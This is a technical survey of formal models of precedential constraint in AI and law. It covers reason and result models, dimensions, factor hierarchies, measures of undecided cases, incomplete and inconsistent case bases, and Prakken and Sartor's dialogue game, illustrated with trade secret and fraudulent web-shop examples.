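Trevor Bench-Capon agrees that Jack should be free to refuse, but thinks the method of flattening is at fault. He would include both the clothes and the homework in the flattened reason, since the homework neutralized Emma's inattention. Canavotto and Horty reply that turning in homework is not a reason to give a child ice cream, because parents expect it. It is what the philosopher Jonathan Dancy calls an enabler, something that lets another reason take effect without being a reason itself. The reason model cannot represent enablers, and in this example the hierarchy is needed to identify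 them. Bench-Capon's repair gives the right answer here, but it records a reason that Jo did not have.

### Whether intermediate findings should bind at all

Bench-Capon's main objection is that intermediate factors are not part of the law. Issues are part of the law because they appear in legislation, leading precedents and authoritative commentaries, and judges have to resolve them, so he accepts that decisions on issues can bind. But the people who build the models create the levels between the factors and the issues, and he sees no sign that judges use these levels or would acknowledge them. He also points out that CATO introduced intermediate factors only to show which factors can substitute for or cancel one another, and that IBP dropped them.

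Canavotto and Horty do not dispute this for trade secret law, in which they claim no expertise. They are interested in reasoning about norms more generally, and they think people often agree on intermediate factors, as they do on basic ones. They add that a grouping can be useful to a program and still be real. For example, folding clothes and making a bed can substitute for each other because both are part of tidying a room.

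The disagreement therefore seems to be mostly about whether the decision-makers share the hierarchy. If Jo had only said "yes, because you folded your clothes", it would be unfair to hold Jack to a ranking of home over school. If she gave the whole explanation and Jack accepts the scheme, ignoring it would disregard most of what she decided.

Bench-Capon also objects that, even when everyone accepts the hierarchy, different factors can establish the same finding with different strengths. Perhaps interrupting a teacher is much worse than being inattentive, and Jo would not have overlooked it. The label "misbehaved at school" hides this difference, just as "disclosed to outsiders" hid the difference between three people and 300.

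*Defending the hierarchical result models of precedential constraint* (Prakken and van Woerkom, 2025) responds to this criticism by defending a different hierarchical model. In *Hierarchical Precedential Constraint* (2023), van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues had proposed that reasoning should pass through a series of intermediate concepts, partly because they wanted to explain the decisions of automated systems. Their model extends the result model, so it relies on *a fortiori* comparisons, while Canavotto and Horty's uses the reasons for each step. Prakken and van Woerkom argue that Bench-Capon really treats intermediate factors as dimensions in some of his examples, and that van Woerkom's version with dimensions handles those examples correctly.

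This answers the criticism but makes precedents less binding. If school misbehavior comes in degrees and interrupting is worse than being inattentive, Max's case is weaker than Emma's, so Jack is no longer bound *a fortiori* to give him ice cream. The reply also applies only to the result-based models. A reason model with dimensions would have to avoid the collapse at every level of the hierarchy.

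### When the extra work is worth it

Yes-or-no factors are enough for most features. A dimension is worth adding when cases with the same factors have come out differently and the degree of some feature seems to explain why, or when the parties regularly argue about how much is too much. Even then, the result model is the best place to start, since it needs only the facts, the outcomes and the direction of each dimension.

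The more elaborate models are worth using when courts state thresholds, as in "18 months is enough". If courts give a minimum on every dimension, Prakken's version with complete rules is the simplest choice. If they mention only one dimension, the modeler has to decide whether later courts may make exceptions based on the others. If so, Horty's separation requirement allows such exceptions without switching points. Rigoni's model is better if people agree on which values are neutral, because later courts then can't use a neutral value as a reason to depart from the precedent.

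Intermediate findings are worth modeling when decision-makers state them and broadly agree on how they fit together, and when new cases tend to involve new combinations of basic factors. Max's case involved a new combination, since he shared no basic factor with Emma. If the record contains only facts and outcomes, a modeler who adds a hierarchy supplies priorities that nobody decided on, and it is safer to use that hierarchy to find arguments than to say what a court must do.

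## Measuring how much a set of cases leaves undecided

A test for forced outcomes can sort every fact situation that the factors allow into three groups: those the plaintiff must win, those the defendant must win, and undecided cases, which a court may decide either way. The size of the undecided group measures how much freedom the precedents leave courts.

### Counting 64 fact situations

Prakken's trade secret example has six factors, so it allows 2⁶ = 64 fact situations, few enough to check by hand. The table pairs each of the eight possible sets of plaintiff factors with each of the eight possible sets of defendant factors. It uses the reason model, with deception as the only reason in the deception case, and obtainability and disclosure together as the reason in the bribery case.

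In the column headings, O means the information was obtainable elsewhere, T means the plaintiff told outsiders, and R means the product can be reverse-engineered. P means the plaintiff must win, D means the defendant must win, and a dot means the case is undecided. The question mark is Prakken's new case, which is also undecided.

| Plaintiff's factors | none | O | T | O, T | R | O, R | R, T | O, R, T |
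|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | · | · | · | D | · | · | · | D |
| bribed | · | · | · | D | · | · | · | D |
| measures | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · |
| bribed, measures | · | · | · | · | · | · | ? | · |
| deceived | P | P | P | P | · | · | · | · |
| deceived, bribed | P | P | P | P | · | · | · | · |
| deceived, measures | P | P | P | P | · | · | · | · |
| all three | P | P | P | P | · | · | · | · |

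The plaintiff must win in the 16 fact situations where four rows meet four columns, and the defendant must win in the 4 where two rows meet two columns. The two precedents therefore settle 20 of the 64 fact situations and leave 44 undecided.

Under the result model, the deception case helps only plaintiffs who also took security measures, which leaves them the 8 fact situations in the bottom two rows. The defendant keeps his 4 because the court in the bribery case relied on every factor in his favor. The number of decided situations falls to 12.

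Now suppose a court decides the new case for the defendant solely because the product is reverse-engineerable. Defendants must then win in the top four rows of the last four columns. Two of those 16 cells already contain a D, so the total rises from 20 to 34. If the court relies on reverse-engineerability and disclosure together, the block covers only the last two columns. Its 8 cells include the same two Ds, so the total rises from 20 to 26.

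| Case base | Plaintiff must win | Defendant must win | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two precedents, result model | 8 | 4 | 52 |
| Two precedents, reason model | 16 | 4 | 44 |
| New case added, reason R and T | 16 | 10 | 38 |
| New case added, reason R alone | 16 | 18 | 30 |

### What makes a precedent reach further

The blocks in the grid follow a simple formula. If the list has *n* factors for the winning side, the court's reason contains *r* of them, and the case contained *c* factors for the losing side, the decision settles

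2ⁿ⁻ʳ × 2ᶜ

fact situations. For the deception case this is 2² × 2² = 16. (With several precedents, any overlap has to come off the total.) Each factor that the court leaves out of its reason doubles the precedent's reach, and so does each opposing factor that the winner overcame.

Under the result model, a case that a plaintiff won with nothing against her does little for later plaintiffs, who can rely on it only if nothing counts against them either. The most useful precedent for plaintiffs is one in which the plaintiff won with little in her favor and a lot against her.

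A court that gives a broad reason also decides disputes that nobody has argued before it. If it relies on reverse-engineerability alone, for example, it settles the case against a plaintiff who took security measures, whose employee was bribed, and who never disclosed anything to outsiders, even though her claim is stronger than that of the plaintiff who actually lost. If the court is unsure that she should lose, it should include disclosure in its reason.

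The order in which disputes come up matters too. If the court had decided the new case for the plaintiff because of her security measures, the precedents would require a decision for the plaintiff in 28 fact situations and for the defendant in 4. Four fact situations, including the new case, would have to go to the plaintiff after that decision but to the defendant after a decision based on reverse-engineerability alone. Either decision would have been consistent with the earlier precedents.

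As long as the case base stays consistent, new decisions never make a settled case undecided again. Under Prakken's shortcut, a forced outcome comes from a single precedent that has no relevant difference from the new case. Later decisions don't change that precedent's facts or reason, so it still forces the same outcome. The undecided group can grow if a court overrules a precedent or reads it more narrowly, or if someone adds factors to the list. For example, with a seventh factor that favors the defendant, the two precedents would settle 24 of 128 fact situations instead of 20 of 64.

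### From six factors to 26

CATO's list of 26 factors allows 2²⁶ = 67,108,864 fact situations. *Factors, Issues and Values*, by Al-Abdulkarim, Atkinson and Bench-Capon, compares this with the case bases of HYPO, CATO and IBP, each of which had fewer than 200 cases. The three researchers suspect that fewer than 67 million precedents exist.

By this formula, a precedent with three factors for the winner and two for the loser settles 4,096 of CATO's fact situations under the result model. Two hundred such precedents would settle only about 1.2% of the total, even if no two of them settled the same situation.

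That percentage exaggerates the problem, since most of the 67 million combinations contain far more factors than the few in a typical dispute. Only 83,682 of CATO's fact situations have five factors or fewer, and the same 200 precedents could decide up to 19% of those. Counting combinations doesn't give the share of lawsuits that are undecided, because some combinations come up constantly and others never do. Parties may also settle out of court when the precedents are clear, which would make undecided cases a larger share of those that reach judges.

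Al-Abdulkarim and colleagues point out that a court cannot abstain. When no precedent settles the dispute, the judge's decision extends the law.

### How few precedents might be enough

The number of combinations drops sharply if courts decide a case one issue at a time. Al-Abdulkarim and colleagues imagine splitting CATO's factors between two issues, whether the information was a trade secret and whether the defendant misappropriated it. One issue has six factors per side and the other has seven, which leaves 2¹² combinations to settle for the first and 2¹⁴ for the second, or 20,480 in all. With five issues and three factors per side on each, there are 320.

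The combinations add up instead of multiplying because the plaintiff needs to win both issues, and how she wins them doesn't matter. If a strong showing on misappropriation could make up for weak secrecy, courts would have to consider the two issues together, and the number of combinations would rise steeply again.

*Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (Bench-Capon, 2021) extends this to a tree of 16 questions. For example, whether the information was obtainable affects whether it was valuable, which in turn affects whether it was a trade secret. No question depends directly on more than five others or on more than five factors, so none needs more than 2⁵ = 32 precedents. The combinations for all 16 questions total roughly 150. Some combinations are impossible (a plaintiff cannot restrict disclosures she never made) and some precedents answer more than one question, so Bench-Capon concludes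 that fewer than 150 precedents would settle the whole tree, even under the result model. The reason model would require even fewer.

A precedent can settle more cases when courts compare issues rather than whole cases. In *Mason v. Jack Daniel Distillery* (1987), the court held that the recipe for a drink called Lynchburg Lemonade was not barred from being a trade secret merely because it was easy to duplicate. Bench-Capon takes the decision to mean that security measures outweigh reverse-engineerability. The defendant in *Mason* had breached a confidence, whereas the defendant in Prakken's new case bribed an employee. If courts compare whole cases, this difference prevents the new plaintiff from relying on *Mason*, even under the reason model. If they compare issues, the difference doesn't matter, since nobody disputes that bribery is improper. The new plaintiff can then cite *Mason* on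 reverse-engineerability and the deception case on disclosure, and she wins a case that the two precedents leave undecided when courts compare whole cases.

The figure of 150 rests on several assumptions besides the one that issues don't trade off against each other:

- **Everyone accepts the tree.** Some of its questions come from the *Restatement of Torts*, but others are groupings of the kind that Bench-Capon elsewhere says are not part of the law. If decisions on those groupings don't bind, courts have to weigh the factors beneath them directly, and the number of combinations goes up.
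- **The right cases come to court.** There has to be a precedent for nearly every combination. Litigation doesn't deliver cases so neatly, and a hundred lawsuits about the same common combination settle it only once.
- **Factors are simply present or absent.** Bench-Capon acknowledges that they often come in degrees. He also acknowledges that the law changes and that some past decisions are probably biased or wrong.

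The figure also leaves out some of the precedents a working body of law needs. Bench-Capon and Atkinson (2021), in *Precedential Constraint*, distinguish preference precedents, which settle conflicts between factors, from framework precedents, which establish the issues, and ascription precedents, which establish when facts amount to a factor. The 150 are all preference precedents, so the estimate is best read as a lower limit for a settled area of law. The estimate is still a good reason to model issues, because someone could actually collect a few hundred cases.

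### When some of the facts are missing

All these counts assume that the court knows which factors are present. Often it doesn't, and finding out takes time and money. *Justification, stability and relevance for case-based reasoning with incomplete focus cases* (Odekerken, Bex and Prakken, 2023) works out when the missing facts can no longer affect the outcome. It uses the result model with dimensions, treating a factor as a dimension with two values.

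Their example is a system that helps police analysts spot fraudulent web shops. (The Dutch police use a simplified version.) Software can look up some facts, such as the number of complaints, but it may overlook a page of terms and conditions, and it can't detect a fake payment option, because someone has to start paying to find out. The example has three precedents:

| Trustmark | Terms page | Fake payment option | Complaints | Decision |
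|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 10 | Legitimate |
| No | No | Yes | 5 | Fraudulent |
| No | Yes | Yes | 2 | Fraudulent |

For each unknown fact, the analyst lists the values it might have. Each way of filling in all the unknowns is a completion. If every completion falls into the same group (legitimate, fraudulent or undecided), the case is stable, and the analyst can stop investigating.

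Suppose a new shop has a trustmark, a terms page and four complaints, and nobody has tested its payment options. The case is stable because an earlier shop with a trustmark and a terms page passed despite a fake payment option and ten complaints, so the new shop must pass whatever the test result.

Another shop has no trustmark and six complaints. The software found no terms page but may have missed one, and again nobody has tested the payment options. If there is a fake payment option, the shop is at least as suspicious as the third precedent, with or without a terms page, and the analyst must classify it as fraudulent. If there isn't, no precedent settles the case. The analyst should therefore test the payment options and doesn't need to look for the terms page. In general, a missing fact is worth finding out if the result would depend on it for some possible values of the other unknowns.

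The same reasoning applies to the trade secret example. Suppose the defendant deceived the plaintiff, who had taken security measures but had also disclosed the information to outsiders. The parties don't need to find out whether the information was obtainable elsewhere, because the plaintiff in the deception case won even though it was. But they should find out whether the product can be reverse-engineered. If it can't, the plaintiff must win, and if it can, the court may decide either way.

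Checking every completion soon becomes impractical, since six unknown dimensions with six possible values each give 46,656 completions. Usually the analyst needs to check only two, one with every unknown set to the value worst for the shop and one with every unknown set to the value best for it. If the worst version must pass, so must all the others, which are at least as good for the shop. If the best and worst versions fall into the same group, the case is stable. This shortcut requires each dimension to have a single best and a single worst possible value. Where some values can't be ranked against each other, there may be many extreme versions to check, and Odekerken and colleagues prove that no method is likely to be fast in every such case.

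### Precedents with missing facts

The facts of a precedent may be incomplete too. In Odekerken, Bex and Prakken (2023), *Precedent-based reasoning with incomplete cases*, the outcome of such a precedent applies to every combination of values that its unknown facts might have, which makes the precedent stronger. Suppose a court decided for a plaintiff without establishing whether her product could be reverse-engineered. On this reading, later plaintiffs can rely on her case even if their products can be reverse-engineered.

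Bench-Capon and Atkinson argue instead that a factor the opinion doesn't mention played no role in the decision, so the modeler can safely treat it as absent. A later defendant could then distinguish the same precedent by pointing to reverse-engineerability. Their reading seems right when nobody raised the question, because the court never decided that the plaintiff would win either way. If the court knew the question was open and decided anyway, the stronger reading is fairer.

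A decision on incomplete facts can also contradict precedent. Suppose the analyst runs out of time with the second shop and wants to classify it as legitimate without testing its payment options. If that decision is read as covering both possible test results, it would contradict the third precedent. *Precedent-based reasoning with incomplete information for human-in-the-loop decision support* (2024) adds a check of whether the user can assign an outcome to an unstable case without making the case base inconsistent.

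## Handling past decisions that conflict

Horty's test for a forced outcome starts from a consistent case base, which Peters, Bex and Prakken, in *Justifications Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases Using Authoritativeness*, consider an unsafe assumption in practice. One more decision is enough to break it in Prakken's trade secret example. Suppose that a defendant deceived the plaintiff and bribed her employee, but won because she had disclosed the secret to outsiders. The case base is now:

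| | For the plaintiff | For the defendant | Winner | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception case | deceived, security measures | obtainable elsewhere, disclosed | Plaintiff | deceived |
| Bribery case | bribed | obtainable elsewhere, disclosed | Defendant | obtainable elsewhere, disclosed |
| Disclosure case | deceived, bribed | disclosed | Defendant | disclosed |

The court in the deception case ranked deception above disclosure, and the court in the disclosure case did the reverse. Their rankings also conflict when "bribed" is added to "deceived", when "obtainable elsewhere" is added to "disclosed", and when both are added, which makes four contradictory pairs. The bribery case is not involved in any of them.

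The decisions conflict in their reasons but not in their facts and outcomes. This case base is consistent in the result model because the plaintiff who won had taken security measures and the deceived plaintiff who lost had not.

### Why the original test stops working

In the reason model, a decision passes the test only if it leaves the case base consistent. Adding a decision cannot make an inconsistent case base consistent, so if the case base is already inconsistent, every decision fails and, as Prakken notes, both outcomes are forced in every new case. Suppose a plaintiff who took security measures sues over a product that can be reverse-engineered, and no other factors are present. The test requires the judge to decide for both parties, even though none of the three courts weighed those two factors against each other.

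The result model handles conflict better. Prakken proved that his check for relevant differences still gives the right answer in this model when precedents conflict, so the model forces both outcomes only in fact situations that precedents for both sides cover. Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning*, contrast this with ordinary logic, where every statement follows from a single contradiction.

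### Adding no new conflicts

Horty suggested a repair in 2011. Instead of keeping the case base consistent, a court should avoid introducing new inconsistencies. He only sketched the idea, and Canavotto turned it into a definition and worked out its consequences. Let Γ be the case base and inc(Γ) the set of all pairs of reasons that its precedents rank in both orders. A court may make a decision *c* when

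inc(Γ ∪ {*c*}) ⊆ inc(Γ)

The decision must not create any new contradictory pairs. If Γ is consistent, inc(Γ) is empty and the definition gives the same answers as Horty's original one.

Suppose a new plaintiff was deceived, took security measures and disclosed the secret. A decision for the defendant would rank disclosure above deception and security measures together. The deception case ranks them the other way, and the disclosure case does not rank them, because that plaintiff took no security measures. A decision for the defendant would therefore create a new contradiction, so the court may not make it. A decision for the plaintiff because of the deception would only repeat rankings that the deception case already contains, so she must win.

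Suppose instead that the new plaintiff was deceived and took no security measures, while the defendant has disclosure and reverse-engineerability in his favor. The defendant must then win, because a decision for the plaintiff would rank deception above those two factors together. That ranking contradicts the disclosure case, and the deception case doesn't support it because nobody raised reverse engineering there.

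Canavotto also gives an equivalent test that is easier to apply. A precedent defeats a proposed decision if it was decided for the other side, its reason is present in the new case, and the reason proposed for the new decision was present in the precedent. A precedent supports a proposed decision if it was decided for the same side, its reason is part of the proposed reason, and the losing side had every factor in its favor that it has now. A court may make any decision unless some precedent defeats it and none supports it.

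The grid applies this to all 64 fact situations. As before, O means obtainable elsewhere, T means told outsiders, and R means reverse-engineerable. P marks situations the plaintiff must win, D marks those the defendant must win, and a dot marks those no precedent covers. An exclamation mark means precedents cover the situation for both sides, so the court may choose.

| Plaintiff's factors | none | O | T | O, T | R | O, R | R, T | O, R, T |
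|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | · | · | D | D | · | · | D | D |
| bribed | · | · | D | D | · | · | D | D |
| measures | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · |
| bribed, measures | · | · | · | · | · | · | · | · |
| deceived | P | P | ! | ! | · | · | D | D |
| deceived, bribed | P | P | ! | ! | · | · | D | D |
| deceived, measures | P | P | P | P | · | · | · | · |
| all three | P | P | P | P | · | · | · | · |

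Each side must win in 12 situations. The court is free in the other 40, including the four with exclamation marks, which correspond exactly to the four contradictory pairs. Outside those four, both precedents keep their force. The first court held that deception was enough without security measures, but a deceived plaintiff who disclosed her secret is now sure of winning only if she took such measures.

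### What Canavotto proved

Canavotto proved that conflicting precedents never leave a court with no permitted decision or with a duty to decide for both sides. In every fact situation, the plaintiff must win, the defendant must win, or the court may decide for either side.

This follows from her test. The court may decide for the plaintiff, relying on all the factors in the plaintiff's favor, if no precedent defeats that decision. If a precedent does defeat it, the defendant won that earlier case for a reason that is also present in the new case, and the earlier plaintiff had every factor that the new plaintiff has. That precedent therefore supports a decision for the defendant that relies on all the factors in the defendant's favor, and the court may make that decision instead.

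The defeater and supporter test is also practical. Applying the definition directly means checking every pair of opposing reasons, about 67 million with CATO's 26 factors. The test requires at most 400 comparisons for a case base of 200 precedents.

Fungwacharakorn, Bourgne and Satoh (2025), in *An Argumentative Explanation Framework for Generalized Reason Model with Inconsistent Precedents*, show how to explain such a result to the losing side. Their explanations are disputes in which each reply brings in more of the facts. For the plaintiff who was deceived, took security measures and disclosed the secret, the dispute runs roughly as follows. She argues that she should win because the defendant deceived her. He replies that she also disclosed the secret, and that a deceived plaintiff has lost for that reason before. She answers that she had taken security measures, and that no defendant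 has won against a plaintiff who was deceived and had taken them. He has no more facts to add, so her argument stands. The explanation identifies the security measures as the fact that settled the case.

### Choosing when both sides have a precedent

In the four contested situations the court may decide either way, but the precedents might still favor one side. Canavotto suggests comparing decisions by counting, so that one is better than another if it has fewer defeaters and at least as many supporters. Here the count is tied. If the plaintiff was deceived and disclosed the secret, and no other factor is present, a decision for her has the deception case as a supporter and the disclosure case as a defeater. A decision for the defendant has the disclosure case as a supporter and the deception case as a defeater.

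The next decision would break the tie. If a court finds for the plaintiff because of the deception, the next plaintiff with the same facts has two supporters and one defeater, while the defendant has one supporter and two defeaters. The advantage goes to whichever side happens to win first, and winning first is a weak reason to prefer a side. The criterion seems more persuasive when several courts have considered the question independently.

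A similar choice can arise about the reason rather than the outcome. When deception is the plaintiff's only factor and the defendant has both disclosure and reverse-engineerability, the defendant must win, but the court can give different reasons. Relying on disclosure alone contradicts the deception case, though the disclosure case permits this. The court contradicts no past decision if it relies on both factors together. Counting defeaters favors the second reason, although Canavotto leaves open whether avoiding every contradiction is always better.

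A more serious objection is that the model treats both decisions alike, even if one of them breached precedent. If the deception case came first, the court in the disclosure case was bound to find for the plaintiff but found for the defendant. Its decision still frees later courts in four situations where they used to be bound to find for the plaintiff, and requires them to find for the defendant in eight that used to be undecided.

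One alternative is to accept only the outcomes that hold no matter which of the two conflicting decisions is deleted. That leaves just four settled situations, all from the bribery case. This seems too cautious, since the two courts disagreed only about deceived plaintiffs who had disclosed their secrets and taken no security measures. A better answer would use the date of each decision or the rank of each court to decide which precedent prevails, but the basic model does not record this information.

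### Measuring the conflict

There are several ways to measure how inconsistent a case base is. Van Woerkom and colleagues count a precedent as inconsistent if the case base forces the opposite outcome for its facts, and report the share of precedents that are consistent. Another measure is the smallest number of precedents whose removal would make the rest consistent. A third is the number of fact situations for which precedents force both outcomes.

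| Measure | Reason model | Result model |
|---|---|---|
| Precedents whose facts another precedent would decide the other way | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Precedents that clash with at least one other | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Fewest precedents to remove | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Fact situations covered for both sides | 4 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

The first two rows differ because the conflict runs in only one direction. The deception case covers the facts of the disclosure case, but the security measures keep the disclosure case from covering the facts of the deception case. In the result model the two rows always agree because, as Van Woerkom and colleagues show, if one precedent contradicts the outcome of another, the second also contradicts the outcome of the first.

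No single measure of inconsistency is enough. Suppose a case base contains 50 wins for plaintiffs that are consistent with each other and one win for a defendant that contradicts them all. In the result model all 51 precedents are inconsistent, but removing the defendant's win makes the rest consistent. If the share of contradicted precedents is high and the number to remove is low, a few odd decisions probably cause the conflict. If both are high, the conflict is more widespread, and the list of factors may be the cause.

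Peters and colleagues would rather keep every case than delete some. They work on explaining a classifier's predictions by citing its training examples as precedents, and they score each precedent by its "authoritativeness", the degree to which the other cases back it up. For a given precedent, let *a* be the number of cases with the same outcome whose facts were at least as strong for it, including the precedent itself. Let *d* be the number with the opposite outcome even though their facts were at least as strong. One of their formulas is

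*a* / (*a* + *d*)

Their method compares only facts and outcomes, which gives all three trade secret precedents a score of 1. If the comparison uses the courts' reasons instead, the deception case scores 1/2, because the disclosure case went against it. The disclosure case scores 1, because the bribery case agrees with it and nothing contradicts it. So the decision that departed from precedent scores higher than the one it departed from. Another of their formulas divides *a* by the total number of cases, so that common cases count for more than obscure ones. It gives the deception case 1/3 and the disclosure case 2/3, which is the same order. Both formulas measure how far other decisions agree with a given one, which helps in choosing an example to cite but doesn't show which court was right.

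### Finding out what went wrong

The right response to a conflict depends on its cause. The table lists six possible causes of the conflict between the deception case and the disclosure case, and what the precedents would require under each.

| Explanation | Repair | Plaintiff must win | Defendant must win | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first court relied on the security measures too | Correct the recorded reason | 8 | 16 | 40 |
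| The defendant in the disclosure case deceived nobody | Correct the recorded facts | 16 | 8 | 40 |
| The plaintiff in the disclosure case also waited years to sue, and the court relied on this | Add a factor to the list | 16 | 20 | 92 (of 128) |
| The disclosure case was a mistake | Remove it | 16 | 4 | 44 |
| The law changed after the deception case | Remove the deception case | 0 | 16 | 48 |
| The two courts disagreed | Keep both and add no new conflicts | 12 | 12 | 40 |

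Errors in the description are the easiest to check for, because the evidence is in the opinions. Someone who doesn't know the outcomes could ascribe the factors again and compare the results with the original ascriptions. The recorded reasons need the same check as the facts, since this particular conflict disappears if the first court relied on deception and security measures together.

A missing factor is harder to establish. *A Case-Based-Reasoning Analysis of the COMPAS Dataset* (van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with COMPAS, a program that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend. Suppose it gives a woman of 30 with one prior offense a score of 5, and a woman of 25 with two prior offenses a score of 4. Youth and prior offenses both point to a higher risk, so the younger woman's lower score seems to conflict with the older woman's. But there would be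 no conflict if the program also used information about drug problems and the older woman's were much worse.

Alexander and Sherwin's objection to distinguishing applies here too, because anyone who looks hard enough will find a factor that removes the conflict. In the reason model, at least, the fact that the plaintiff waited years to sue does not remove the conflict if the court mentioned the delay but rested its decision on disclosure alone. The best evidence for a missing factor is that the court relied on it and that it also explains decisions other than the one that prompted the search.

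Even good data sometimes leave two possible explanations for a conflict. In the same dataset, van Woerkom and colleagues found one person whose raw risk score of 0.14 became a 7 on the ten-point scale, and another whose lower raw score of 0.11 became an 8. When they compared the conversions with the cut-off points in the developer's guide, most did not match. They consider this an error in the dataset, but they could not rule out that the program used different scales for different groups of people, in which case the missing factor would be the group.

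If the descriptions are right, the disclosure case may be a mistake, a change in the law or an honest disagreement. If the opinion never mentions the deception case, the court may well have overlooked it. English lawyers call a decision made in ignorance of binding authority *per incuriam*, Latin for "through lack of care". *When Precedents Clash* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2024) presents a model in which such decisions, like overruled ones, do not bind later courts. If the law changed, there should be evidence outside the two cases, such as a new statute or a ruling by a higher court, and courts should have decided similar cases one way before the change and the other way after it. If the court in the disclosure case discussed the deception case and rejected its reasoning, and later courts have gone both ways, the courts probably disagree.

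With only three precedents, a mistake can look the same as the first decision under a new approach, and the maintainer may have to wait for later decisions to tell them apart. Until then, Canavotto's rule is a sensible default, provided someone has checked the descriptions.

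## Settling open cases by dispute: Prakken and Sartor's dialogue game

When the precedents permit either outcome, the judge still has to choose one, and each party will argue from those same precedents. Prakken and Sartor (1998) gave this kind of dispute exact rules in *Modelling Reasoning with Precedents in a Formal Dialogue Game*, several years before Horty published his models. In their game, one player has to establish a claim and the other tries to stop her.

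### Turning a precedent into rules

Prakken and Sartor represent a simple precedent by three rules. For the deception case, in which a deceived plaintiff who had taken security measures won, these are:

- If the defendant deceived the plaintiff and she took security measures, the plaintiff wins.
- If the information was obtainable elsewhere and the plaintiff disclosed it, the defendant wins.
- The plaintiff's rule has priority over the defendant's.

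The reason model starts from the factors that the court relied on, and later courts may narrow the rule. Prakken and Sartor start from all the factors that favored the winner, so the rule is as narrow as the case allows, and a later party may broaden it by dropping conditions. For example, a plaintiff who took security measures but was not deceived can drop the deception condition and propose the rule "if the plaintiff took security measures, she wins".

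Her opponent can then distinguish the precedent by adding a rule that the broadened rule does not apply to a case that lacks the dropped condition. Prakken (1998), in *Formalizing Adversarial Reasoning with Precedents*, treats both broadening and distinguishing as ways of introducing premises. A broadened rule is a proposal that the other side can challenge, not a logical consequence of the precedent.

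### Decisions in stages and arguments about priority

Some precedents need more than three rules. Prakken's example is a ruling that a taxpayer had changed his tax residence. The argument against a change was that his company was domestic, his stay abroad was short and he had domestic citizenship. The company owned property in his home country, but its headquarters and president were abroad, and the court found that it was not domestic. It then found that he had changed his residence, because he had given up his house and had no job prospects at home.

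This precedent has four rules, two about the company and two about residence, and a priority for each pair. A later party can cite the part about companies alone, even if the rest of her case is nothing like this one. The priority between the residence rules lets a later taxpayer whose company is domestic rely on the case too. It was not needed to defeat the argument against a change here, which had already failed because the company was not domestic.

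Canavotto and Horty added intermediate findings to the reason model 25 years later, but Bench-Capon's *Some Observations on Modelling Case Based Reasoning With Formal Argument Models* (1999) had already identified when reasoning in stages is suitable. If either of two facts is enough to establish a finding, settling the finding separately prevents a party with both facts from appearing to have a stronger case. If the strength of the finding matters, because a strong finding on one point can make up for a weak one elsewhere, the court has to keep considering the underlying facts.

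The players can also argue about priorities. A priority is the conclusion of a rule, so it can come from a precedent or from another source, such as the principle that a later statute prevails over an earlier one. Bench-Capon notes that Prakken and Sartor assume by default that an extra factor strengthens the side it favors, with exceptions for factors that favor one side separately and the other side in combination.

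### The rules of the game

The player with the claim is the proponent and the other is the opponent. They start with the facts of the new case, which neither can dispute, and a stock of common-sense rules. They can also draw on the case base. The rules of play are:

1. The proponent opens with an argument for her claim, and the players then take turns.
2. An argument may use only the facts, the common-sense rules and what the precedents supply, including broadened rules and distinctions.
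3. Every later move must answer an earlier move by the other player. It need not be the latest one, so a player can go back and try a different reply.
4. The proponent may not repeat an argument.

The proponent has the burden of proof. Her opponent can attack with any argument for the opposite conclusion, without showing that it is stronger. She must then show that her own argument is stronger or that his does not apply. Prakken explains that the game is meant to test a claim, while HYPO's three-step argument is meant to resemble a realistic dispute.

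A player wins at a given stage if the other has no possible reply using the facts, the common-sense rules and whatever the players have already introduced from the precedents. Because players can return to earlier moves, a dispute may have several branches. The proponent can lose a branch and still win if another of her replies to the same attack succeeds, but the opponent needs only one attack that survives every reply.

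### A game on the new trade secret case

In Prakken's undecided case, the defendant bribed the plaintiff's employee, and the plaintiff had taken security measures. But the product can be reverse-engineered, and the plaintiff had disclosed the secret to outsiders. The case base contains the deception case and the bribery case. In the bribery case, obtainability and disclosure together outweighed bribery.

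Suppose it also contains a third precedent, the reverse-engineering case, in which a plaintiff with only security measures in her favor lost because her product was reverse-engineerable. The new case is still undecided under the reason model, because none of the three courts weighed bribery against reverse-engineerability. With the plaintiff as proponent and no relevant common-sense rules, the game could go like this:

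1. The plaintiff opens with the losing rule from the bribery case, "if the defendant bribed an employee, the plaintiff wins". She has not dropped any condition, so the defendant has nothing to distinguish.
2. The defendant takes the winning rule from the same case and drops obtainability, which leaves "if the plaintiff disclosed the secret, the defendant wins".
3. The plaintiff distinguishes the bribery case. This information was not obtainable elsewhere, so the broadened rule does not apply. She is now winning.
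4. The defendant goes back to her opening argument and attacks it with the rule from the reverse-engineering case, "if the product is reverse-engineerable, the defendant wins". He has not dropped any condition either.

The plaintiff now has to show that bribery outweighs reverse-engineerability. No precedent helps her, so the defendant wins.

But if the defendant is the proponent, he loses. If he opens with reverse-engineerability, the plaintiff answers with bribery, and he cannot show that his reason is stronger. If he opens with disclosure, she distinguishes the precedent he took it from.

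In an undecided case, the side that has to prove the claim loses the game. Bench-Capon likewise notes that neither HYPO nor Prakken and Sartor's model can resolve such a case without a burden of proof. He adds that this hardly matters for their purpose, which is to construct arguments. It does matter to a judge, because a burden of proof in court usually settles doubts about the facts, and the doubt here is about the law. It would be a poor reason to decide against the plaintiff that she happened to be the proponent.

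The plaintiff would do better with an argument about priority. If the common-sense rules had included "dishonest conduct by the defendant outweighs the availability of the information", the plaintiff could have used it as the fifth move and won. The reason model cannot represent such an argument, because it records only the ranking that the court finally adopts. The game can therefore settle cases that the reason model leaves open, but only if somebody supplies premises that the precedents don't contain.

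### A case that the reason model settles and the game doesn't

Suppose the defendant deceived a plaintiff who took no security measures and whose secret was obtainable elsewhere and disclosed. The reason model requires a decision for the plaintiff, because the court in the deception case held that deception was enough.

In the game, she has to drop the condition about security measures to use that precedent. The defendant points out that she took none, and she has no answer. The simplest form of the game leaves out the reason the court gave, so the deception case has only the force it would have in the result model.

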